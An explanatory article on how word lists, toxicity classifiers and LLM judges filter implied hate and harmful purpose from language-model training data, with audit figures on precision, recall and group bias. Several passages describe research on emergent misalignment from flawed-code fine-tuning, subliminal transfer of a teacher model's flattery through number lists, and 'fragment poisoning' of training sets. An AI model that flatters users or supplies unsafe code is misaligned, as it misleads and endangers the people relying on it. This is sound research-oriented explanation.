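# Can keyword and classifier filters remove implied intent from AI training data?

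## What do data filters look at, and what is implied intent?

A large language model learns to write by predicting example text, much of which comes from the open web. Developers first run this text through data filters, which are programs that keep or discard each example. Some filters remove spam, duplicates or personal details, while others target harmful content such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons. Implied intent is a harmful attitude or purpose that a reader must infer because no word in the example states it. How much of it a filter can remove depends on what the filter measures and where the harm lies.

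### Where filters sit in training

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in text taken mostly from the web. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. It then added code and scientific papers, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in total. Filters at this stage check documents one by one before training begins.

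Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example prompts and answers, and filters at this stage check each prompt and answer together. Providers such as OpenAI also screen customers' fine-tuning datasets, according to *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and the filter checks those outputs before the student trains on them. In the experiments of *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the filter rejects any output that mentions the trait under study or a close variant of the word, and the teacher keeps generating outputs until enough have passed. Model-written text now enters pretraining as well as SFT, and OpenAI's *Public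 Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among its sources.

Companies disclose little about the filters they use in production. European law requires them to publish a summary of their training data. In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission suggests "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as measures they might report against illegal content, but does not ask for details. In its entry for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says its measures "may include" keyword rules, matching against the digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Technical reports are hardly more informative. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What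 Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 of them and sorted the filtering strategies into eight kinds, but found no strategy for ten models. GPT-4 is one of the ten, although Wang and colleagues say it had both a word list and trained classifiers against erotic content. So most of what outsiders know about how well filters work comes from research papers and openly documented models.

### One page, three filters

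A local newspaper's web page about telephone fraud might report how a caller talked a retired teacher out of her savings, quote the caller's threats, and end with the bank's advice on passwords.

A lexical filter removes text that contains listed words or matches written patterns. The patterns (regular expressions, or regex) let one entry catch several spellings, such as "scam", "scams" and "sc4m". The filter's designers also have to decide how many matches are enough. The best-studied list in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey flags a sentence for one word. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep weapons-relevant biology out of a model, and they required two listed terms in a document. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), working on a similar problem at Anthropic, measured how densely listed names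 occur. With a list of fraud terms, the newspaper page would probably fail all three tests. The page is meant to warn people, but comparing character strings cannot detect that.

A classifier filter is a trained model that gives each text a harm score and removes texts that score above a threshold chosen by its operators. It has learned from labelled examples which words and phrases tend to go with the label "harmful", and many such models can also take a word's context into account. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested one widely used scorer, Perspective API, by splitting each web page into 500-character pieces and giving the page the highest score of any piece. The threshold was 0.4. With this method, the fraud story might score 0.05 in most pieces and 0.6 in the piece with the threats, so the filter would remove the whole page. At a threshold of 0.7,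 it would keep the page. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 for their own classifier, but scores from different classifiers share no common scale, so the higher number doesn't mean that their filter is more lenient.

An LLM judge is a large language model with written instructions to read an example and decide whether it is harmful. The instructions can include distinctions that a word list cannot. Mendu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to label a page "Topical" if it discusses harm and "Toxic" if it promotes harm, so that a developer can keep the first kind and remove the second. A judge with these instructions should keep the fraud story, but it might not. Mendu and colleagues attributed their judge's weaker results on hate and violence to pages that purely report someone else's hateful words.

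Chen and colleagues ruled out running a large judge over every page of a pretraining collection because it would take too much computation. One alternative is to run simpler filters first. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list that cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents without further review. For the later, smaller phase of training, they sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The classifier work took under 1% of the computation needed for training. Another alternative is to train a smaller model on the judge's labels. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label three million web pages and trained a compact classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer is fast enough to filter web-scale data, but it learned the judge's errors on reporting pages as well as its skill.

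### Counting hits and misses

Two numbers describe a filter's performance. Recall is the share of truly harmful examples that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed examples that were truly harmful. An invented batch of 10,000 documents shows how they work:

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
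| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 60 of the 100 harmful documents, so its recall is 60%. Only 60 of the 150 documents it removes are harmful, so its precision is 40%. If the operators lower the threshold, the filter might catch 90 of the harmful documents but remove 900 documents in total, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 10%. Accuracy is useless here because a filter that removed nothing would still classify 99% of the batch correctly.

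Whether to favour precision or recall depends on what the filter is for. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether text about AI shapes the behaviour of models that train on it, prioritised recall. Its pattern filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the paper calls the method likely unsuitable for production. On 491 web pages that two experts had labelled, Mendu and colleagues measured 80% precision and 51% recall for Perspective API, against 87% and 79% for their GPT-4o judge. However, they had tuned the judge's instructions for GPT-4o, and a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, had a recall of 23% with the same instructions.

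Recall can be measured only after someone decides which examples are "truly harmful", and this matters a good deal for implied intent. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) had three workers label each of some 19,000 tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. All three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, though at least two agreed on nearly all of them. If labellers overlook a harmful example and the filter keeps it, the example is counted among the 9,810 as a success.

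### Four places where harm can lie without harmful words

Training data can be harmful because of what a sentence implies, the purpose behind an example, the mix of examples in a dataset, or statistical patterns left by the model that wrote the data. In this order, each case would require a filter to use information further removed from the text itself.

An office memo might read, "Let's use pictures this time, so the sales team can follow." The words are polite, but they imply that salespeople are slow, which a reader notices only by asking why anyone would need pictures. A filter would have to draw the same inference, and it would help to know whether the writer runs the sales team and is joking about herself. ElSherief and colleagues study a serious form of this, implicit hate speech, which they define as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race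 or gender. For each of 6,346 such tweets, they had annotators write out the target and the implied statement in plain words. A word list would need that statement to catch the tweet, but the tweet doesn't contain it. Understanding some of the tweets also requires knowing their source. One laments that Disney will have to hire Americans, and it reads as an attack on immigrants and non-white people only to someone who knows what sort of group posted it.

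Purpose is harder to detect. Suppose a customer asks an assistant for code to store visitors' passwords, and the assistant supplies a working program that saves them in an unprotected file, without mentioning the risk. The same program would be useful in a lesson on common mistakes. To distinguish the two cases, a filter must be able to detect the technical flaw and must examine both what the customer asked for and what the answer disclosed. Even then, carelessness and malice can produce identical text. The judge in Mendu and colleagues' work has an easier task, because the wording of a page that promotes self-harm usually reveals its purpose. Flawed code supplied without a warning matters to developers because fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies this effect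 using unsafe advice on medicine and extreme sports.

Harm can also come from a set of examples when no single example is harmful. If an assistant's training data includes five hundred restaurant recommendations, each for a decent place at a fair price, but one person owns all the restaurants, a filter that checks examples one at a time will pass every one, however accurately it judges each. To catch the problem, it would need access to the whole set, a record of who owns what, and some idea of what an even-handed set would look like. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses sets of this kind, representing figures such as Stalin with 16 questions and answers each about birthplace, diet, family and the like. No single answer is harmful, but together they point to the person. The paper puts these facts in a model's prompt, not its training data, so it shows how someone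 can build such a set but not what a model would learn from it. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to try the same trick on training data, and call it fragment poisoning.

Statistical traces in model-written text can also pass on a trait. Suppose a developer instructs a teacher model to flatter everyone, has it write ten thousand lists of random numbers, and trains a student model on the lists. The student then flatters more than before. Researchers have observed this kind of effect and call it subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a teacher passing on behavioural traits through semantically unrelated outputs. A filter would need information about which model wrote the lists, what that model is like, and how its lists differ from those it would have written without the instruction to flatter. Experimenters can arrange this comparison.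 *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* runs a matched teacher without the trait alongside each teacher that has it. A developer who collects model-written text from the web usually has no matched teacher to compare against.

These traces are not intent in the ordinary sense, because nobody implies anything by a list of random numbers. They belong with the other cases because they also test the assumption that a model learns nothing bad from clean-looking data. They are a harder test, because a better reader would find the insult in the memo about the sales team, but the numbers have no hidden meaning to find.

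### Removing an example and removing a disposition

A filter deletes individual texts from a dataset, but developers care about the trained model. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or giving them unsafe code, as opposed to a piece of knowledge. A disposition has been removed if the trained model does not behave that way, which only tests of the model can establish.

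The gap between the two appears even when filters target knowledge, which should be the simplest thing to filter. Chen and colleagues first compared their filters on documents they had generated. The LLM judge scored highest, with an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 0.96 out of 1. They then used it as a second check after a classifier on real pretraining data and trained a model on what remained. Despite the judge's high score, that model did slightly better on questions about dangerous weapons knowledge than a model trained with no filtering. The researchers tentatively suggest that real web documents differ from the generated ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt.

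Dispositions may be even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of its sources, whereas a model can show a propensity (their word for a disposition) without precise knowledge. This might explain why filtering worked for the biology knowledge in their study while other teams' filtering of toxic text gave mixed results. If they are right, the 40 harmful documents that the filter missed in the table above could matter more for a disposition than for scientific knowledge. Forty of a hundred pages on a laboratory method might still lack the step that makes it work, but forty of a hundred rude replies would all teach rudeness and might be enough for the model to learn it.

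## What do word lists and text patterns catch and miss?

After choosing the words for a lexical filter, its designers decide what counts as a match, how many matches trigger deletion, and how much text to delete. These choices determine most of the filter's behaviour. The same code can run on web pages, fine-tuning answers or transcripts of an AI agent at work.

### From a match to a deletion

Suppose the list contains "kill". The program usually ignores capitals, so "Kill" and "KILL" also count. If it searches for those four letters anywhere, it matches "killed" and "killer", but also "skillet". To exclude "skillet", the designers can add a word boundary, a pattern symbol that matches the edge of a word. With a boundary only at the front, the pattern matches any word that starts with "kill", including "killed". With boundaries at both ends, it matches only "kill", and the designers have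 to list every other form they want.

One filter can combine several matching rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which documents the web text behind the Falcon models, describes a filter that detects pornographic sites from their web addresses alone. It matches unmistakable terms even inside a longer string, because some site owners try to disguise them. The developers kept "ass" out of this group because it occurs in "massachusetts". The filter matches words such as "porn" only as whole words. It counts milder words such as "sex" and "webcam" only if the address contains at least two of them, which helps it avoid blocking medical and legal pages.

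A filter can also require a combination of words. The 685-term blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* is meant to find text about AI, especially stories in which AI behaves badly. Any one of 221 terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", is enough to remove a document, but "robot" counts only if a word such as "kills" or "dangerous" appears anywhere in the same document. This is about as close as a word list comes to representing who did what to whom, but it is still a rough approximation. For example, the filter flagged a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, which mentions a robot that finds land mines for the US Army.

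Once there are enough matches, the filter may delete the sentence, the page or the whole site. Deleting a sentence leaves the rest of its argument in the data, and deleting a page can remove thousands of words because of one. A site list removes pages without checking their text. RefinedWeb started from a public list of about 4.6 million sites and tested it on 832 million pages, of which it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). A manual check of the sites with the most matches found blogging platforms and popular-culture news among them. Fewer than 100 sites were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant part of what it removed.

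Site lists can catch implied intent because they filter by publisher, removing a polite article on a white supremacist site along with the crude ones. Readers need the same kind of information about the source to understand the tweet about Disney hiring Americans. However, RefinedWeb's list had only 390 entries for hate and aggression, compared with 4.5 million for adult content, and blocking a site cannot remove one user's posts from a large platform while keeping another's.

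### The bad-words list and C4

The best-documented word list began at the stock-photo company Shutterstock. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Staff chose the entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and they call the result subjective.

The builders of C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a web dataset for training the language model T5, took one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every page that contained a word on this list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. Using the list reduced the dataset from 395 million pages to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages averaged about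 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the others, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics.

The losses also fell unevenly across groups. The researchers used a model trained on tweets to assign each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are estimates, and the first two varieties were rare even before filtering. The list was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages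 that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers found that 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues expect models to perform poorly on text from and about the groups that lose most, though they did not train any models to test this. They recommend against using blocklists on web data.

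### Eight strategies and a test of seven filters

Dodge and colleagues could do this audit because C4's list and code were public. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, developers of the earliest language models did not filter for harm and a second wave published their filtering methods, but current reports tend to describe filtering in only a sentence or two.

Three of the eight strategies in their survey work by choosing good text. BERT's developers used only Wikipedia and books, others collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and quality filters keep pages that resemble such trusted sources. Another three remove bad text, using blacklists of sites, word lists and similar rules, or toxicity classifiers. In the seventh, used by a few projects, people picked the sites or wrote the examples themselves. The eighth, "safety policy", covers teams that rely on their own assessment.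 Google, for example, said it filtered Gemini's data "based on our policies".

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on five Common Crawl samples of about 103,000 pages each. They counted the mentions of named people that each filter removed and grouped those people by gender and origin. The "post-colonial" group roughly covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

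| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
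| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (the Reddit links) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. Some of that gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the unfiltered data. Removing pornographic pages may do no harm in itself, but it still leaves fewer mentions of women in the dataset.

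The filters also removed different material, so a developer who picks a filter is choosing which kind of harm to look for. The Shutterstock list matched mostly sexual terms. Hatebase, a lexicon of hate speech, matched terms for race and sexuality, but its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to". Among the classifiers, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. The quality filters removed by far the most text but were poor at finding harm. The one based on OpenWebText discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had flagged.

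### Wrong removals and misses

The removal rates in the table don't show how much of the removed text was harmful. In a later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on Common Crawl sentences and asked two annotators to read 500 of them. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, often because they contained practical information or a political view. This suggests that false alarms are common, but it is not an estimate of precision on the whole web, because there were only two annotators and the researchers deliberately included extra cases on which the automated systems disagreed.

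What a word list flags also depends on which of a group's words it includes. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Hatebase flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, because its list of slurs lacks transgender vocabulary. Models can also flag groups unevenly. Stranisci and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's prompts and answers, and all three flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

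Filters can also make the opposite error and keep harmful text because its words are ordinary. All four filters passed an advertisement that promises "endless possibilities of interactive pleasure" with webcam performers, though an annotator thought it objectified sex workers. The annotators wanted to keep some similar advertisements so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. Even careful readers may not agree on what counts as a miss, which makes the total number of misses hard to estimate. One of the guardrails, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed as toxic or demeaning, but the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

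An earlier experiment gives better evidence that word lists leave harmful pages behind. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short statements of racist and nationalist views. They then used a language model to calculate how likely each statement was to follow each page, and removed the pages that made any of the statements too likely. This method removed a further 3.7% of the data after a word list had been applied. Models trained on the remaining data wrote less toxic text than models trained on data filtered by the word list alone. The method also flagged many harmless pages. Human readers judged only 9.43% of the pages it marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of the pages it marked to keep.

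Some writers also evade word lists by misspelling slurs or agreeing on a harmless word to use instead. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) lists "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as words with a hateful second meaning. A developer who adds "banana" to the list will catch a few of these posts, but also many harmless texts, such as recipes.

### Would a longer list help?

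To see how this trade-off develops, suppose a company wants to train a writing assistant on 10,000 staff emails, 100 of which suggest that a colleague is stupid. One of them is the memo that recommends pictures "so the sales team can follow". The company uses a filter that removes any email containing a listed word. The list starts with "idiot" and "moron". The company then repeatedly reads some of the demeaning emails that got through and adds a word from them to the list.

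| Words on the list | Demeaning emails caught (of 100) | Harmless emails removed (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot", "moron" | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| the same plus "simple" | 14 | 344 | 4% |
| the same plus "pictures" | 17 | 554 | 3% |
| the same plus "follow" | 26 | 1,454 | 2% |

Recall has risen from 8% to 26%, and the filter now deletes almost 15% of the emails. The last word, "follow", did the most damage. It caught nine more demeaning emails but removed 900 harmless ones, so about one in a hundred of its deletions was correct, roughly the same as deleting emails at random. A listed word is useful only if it is more common in harmful text than in harmless text. Unlike "moron", "follow" is about as common in both, because the insult in the memo comes from what the sentence assumes about the sales team.

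The company could filter out only emails that contain both "pictures" and "follow". That would keep most of the harmless emails, but the filter would still remove "Pictures from the picnic to follow" and miss "Let's draw it this time, so that sales can keep up".

### When a list is good enough

Long lists do better when the target is a topic with its own vocabulary. *Alignment Pretraining* designed its blocklist to catch all 230 labelled documents about misbehaving AI or similar non-human beings while flagging less than 10% of the training data. This was realistic because people rarely write about AI without using its terms. The most frequent matches were technical expressions such as "machine learning" and "neural networks", so the filter certainly removed a lot of harmless text, but this did little damage to the model. After assistant training, it averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general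 ability, against 0.49 for a model trained on unfiltered data. Other documents had replaced the deleted ones, which is easy to arrange when there is plenty of web text.

Lists also take little compute to run, and anyone with the list can trace a deletion to the entry that caused it. The developer can then correct a mistake by removing that entry, as RefinedWeb's developers did with the blogging platforms. A classifier's score doesn't show what caused a deletion, and correcting a mistake usually means retraining the classifier.

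For these reasons, developers often combine lists with other filters. Wang and colleagues describe site lists, word lists and classifiers used together on pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues used their list to decide which documents a classifier should check. This second arrangement reduces wrong removals, since the classifier can keep a harmless page that contains listed words. It doesn't reduce misses, because a document with too few listed words goes into the training data without reaching the classifier. The risk is small with laboratory biology, which is hard to explain without technical terms, but the memo about the sales team would pass the word list and never be checked by the classifier, however good it was.

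## How well do toxicity classifiers recognise implied hate and harmful purpose?

If the memo about the sales team did reach a classifier, its score would depend mostly on the classifier's training examples.

### What a classifier learns from its labels

To train a toxicity classifier, developers collect texts and have people label each one as toxic or not. The classifier converts each text into numbers and combines them, using adjustable weights, into a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. The classifier learns to give high scores to texts that resemble those labelled toxic. The resemblance can come from any feature that helps predict the label, even one that played no part in the annotators' decisions.

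The features that help a classifier depend on how researchers collected the texts. Offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so researchers search for slurs or for users who have posted hate before, according to Yin and Zubiaga. In one popular Twitter dataset, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech, and "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely associated with hate speech. A classifier can do well on this dataset by recognising two people's writing styles or an argument about sport. The F1 scores of two leading models fell by about 30 points out of 100 when researchers tried them on a different dataset.

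Group names can mislead a classifier in the same way. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API. In one set of short posts they used, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for a minority group as hateful. A classifier trained on posts like these could learn that the name itself predicts hate. To test the services for this problem, the researchers replaced the names of minority groups with those of majority groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts.

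Such a classifier will flag some harmless sentences because they name a group. It will also tend to miss insults that contain neither a slur nor a group name, such as the memo.

### Six kinds of implicit hate

*Latent Hatred* became a standard test for this second error. ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups. They kept only tweets on the groups' favourite topics, then discarded any that an existing classifier labelled offensive or that contained a word from two lists of slurs and swear words. A keyword filter using those lists would therefore catch almost nothing in the dataset.

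The researchers sorted the implicit hate into six kinds and trained several classifiers to separate it from harmless tweets. The last column gives the share of each kind that their best classifier missed.

| Kind of implicit hate | What the message does | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement to violence | Praises a hate group or its power | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Casts white people as the real victims of racism | 29.6% |
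| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links a group to crime or terrorism, or denies the Holocaust | 23.3% |
| Inferiority language | Treats one group as worth less than another | 12.3% |
| Irony | Mocks a group through sarcasm or jokes | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Hints at harm, or calls for a group to lose its rights | 5.5% |

Irony may look surprisingly easy here because of how the researchers built the dataset. They had found only 134 ironic tweets, 241 about inferiority and 57 threats, so they added tweets that an earlier classifier had picked out and posts from other datasets. These three kinds have the fewest misses. The researchers warn that the added tweets may be easier to classify and that the posts from other datasets contain patterns a model can exploit.

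Perspective API, trained on explicit hate, had a recall of 61% and a precision of 50%. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on 60% of the dataset, performed best. With extra examples made by translating tweets into Russian and back, it reached a recall of 73%, a precision of 68% and an F1 score of 0.70. A much simpler model that only counts words and short phrases had an F1 score of 0.64, so vocabulary accounted for much of what the classifiers could detect, even without slurs. Giving BERT facts about the people and groups in the tweets did not help.

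The researchers also read 100 of the hateful tweets that the best classifier had missed. About 15% contained coded symbols, such as triple parentheses around a name to mark it as Jewish. A developer could add these to a word list, but most of the others had no such marker. In 19%, the hate came from connecting two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white". Another 25% depended on how the writer portrayed someone, for example by calling a Nazi soldier "super cool". Recognising the rest required common sense or an understanding of idiom, metaphor or irony. The classifier also too often flagged tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black".

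### Measuring how implicit a sentence is

Tweets sorted into explicit and implicit still differ widely within each group. In *IMPSCORE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed a score for how implicit a sentence is, defined as the distance between its literal and intended meanings. "You are talking too loudly" has a low score because the two are nearly the same. "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" can make the same complaint, but the listener has to work it out.

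To calculate the score, a language model first converts the sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The program derives two shorter lists from it, one for the literal meaning (*s*) and one for the intended meaning (*p*), and converts the second so that the two are comparable. The score is then

*I* = 1 − cos(*s*, *p*).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so *I* runs from 0 (fully explicit) to 2. The researchers trained the program on pairs of sentences, one implicit and one explicit. Whenever the implicit sentence scored less than 0.5 above the explicit one, training adjusted the program to widen the gap. On pairs not used in training, the program gave the implicit sentence the higher score 95% of the time. In a study with ten people, it ranked sentences about as well as the participants did.

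The score measures how indirect a sentence is, not whether it is harmful. In one of the most implicit sentences in the study, the speaker passes a difficult project to a colleague by praising how well the colleague handles tricky ones. A filter that removed implicit sentences would therefore delete a lot of ordinary politeness. The score is still useful for checking where other filters fail.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues divided the hateful sentences in three datasets into eight bands by how implicit they were scored to be. They asked GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B whether each sentence was problematic, and also ran OpenAI's moderation tool on each one. In two of the datasets, all three systems caught a steadily smaller share of the sentences as they became more implicit, and very few in the top bands. In the third, the two language models did better on the most implicit band, which the researchers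 attributed to its sentences being very similar to one another.

The trend fits the other evidence, but the test has two weaknesses. First, all the sentences were hateful, so the test measured recall but not how many harmless sentences each system would flag. Second, more than half of the program's training pairs came from the same three datasets, and GPT-3.5 had written the explicit sentence in each of those pairs, so the score may partly reflect GPT-3.5's style.

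### Moderation services and LLM judges

In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues compared the services on Civil Comments, a set of mostly explicit reader comments, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written sentences in which over 98% of the toxic examples are implicit.

| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | Harmless ToxiGen sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
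| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate. OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% is probably too low, because the audit also lists the service's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%. Half the sentences were hateful, so that accuracy would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. Google missed relatively little, but it flagged so many harmless sentences that it would be a poor filter.

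Perspective API missed three quarters of the implicit hate, partly because of the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence chosen at random, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A developer could therefore catch more of the hate by lowering the threshold, but this would also flag more harmless sentences. On a set of human-written posts that imply stereotypes, Perspective missed 55%.

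The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. In the hateful sentences that the services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the toxicity score, so a polite insult can score lower than a neutral sentence.

These tests can't be repeated on Perspective API after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss the consequences for research that relied on the service to measure toxicity.

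An LLM judge can also miss much implied hate, even when it reasons before answering. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 ToxiGen sentences about six groups. The model caught 42% of the hateful sentences with a plain instruction, 51% when the instructions included a few examples, and 59% when it reasoned step by step. It correctly passed more than 95% of the harmless sentences each time. Detection varied widely between groups. With the plain instruction, the model caught 75% of the hate against Black people but only 22% of the hate against Asian people.

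The researchers then let the judge consult a second copy of the model, which had been given Wikipedia articles about the target group. Recall rose to 75%, and the judge still passed 97% of the harmless sentences. The background helps with sentences such as a call to return to how things were in the South, which a reader recognises as hateful only by thinking of slavery and segregation. The system still missed a remark that most of the people cleaning up at a cinema are Asian. It also had an advantage over a web filter because it received the name of the target group with each sentence.

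*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) divides comments into three types that need different handling. "Shallow" comments show their intent openly. "Targeted" comments refer indirectly to a person, group or event, so the filter needs the relevant fact. "Context-dependent" comments, such as praise for how "brave" a woman is to wear something, could be sincere or cruel depending on the situation. The system first predicts a comment's type, then sends shallow comments to a small classifier. For targeted comments, GPT-4 writes an explanation that is given to a small classifier along with the comment. For context-dependent comments, GPT-4 works out a likely situation using rules it has refined on training examples.

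On a dataset that appears to be *Latent Hatred*, the system classified 69.6% of comments correctly, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 alone. The explanations made the biggest difference. Accuracy on targeted comments was 81% with them and 60% when a small classifier worked from the comment alone. Accuracy on context-dependent comments rose less, from 60% to 68%, as GPT-4 can supply missing facts but can only guess the situation in which a comment was made. The system did not flag "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which the researchers had labelled as hateful because it alludes to the persecution of minorities.

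BERT classified about 78% of the *Latent Hatred* tweets correctly in 2021, after training on thousands of labelled tweets from the same source. The newer systems may seem to do worse, but they had seen only a handful of examples. Training on similar data still helps a great deal, although Yin and Zubiaga's review suggests much of the benefit disappears when the data changes. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 are now old models, and newer ones may be better at recognising implied hate.

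Processing time is another obstacle to filtering web data. The three-part system took 1.84 seconds per comment on one dataset, compared with about 0.05 seconds or less for small classifiers. At that speed, processing a million comments one at a time would take about three weeks. An LLM judge is more practical for fine-tuning data, since there is much less of it.

### Discussing harm and promoting it

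A filter for pretraining data must also recognise harmful purposes other than hate. Mendu and colleagues distinguish topical pages from toxic ones in five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For example, an IBM article about ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

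To build their test set, the researchers used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to pick out pages with any connection to the five areas from a million random web pages. This left about 50,000. They sampled these across many topics and added some unrelated pages, which gave the experts 491 pages to label. They then refined the judge's instructions using separate pages, adding examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning.

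The judge's overall recall is 79%, against 51% for Perspective API, but there are large differences between the five areas. In the table, the judge is scored against the experts, while HarmFormer, the compact classifier trained on the judge's labels, is scored against the judge.

| Area | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's F1 | HarmFormer's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89% | 87% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
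| Illegal activities | 77% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59% | 83% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Ideological harm | 80% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| All toxic pages | 87% | 79% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Both systems did best on sexual content, which has its own vocabulary. They did much worse on hate and ideology, where the writer's attitude to the subject matters more.

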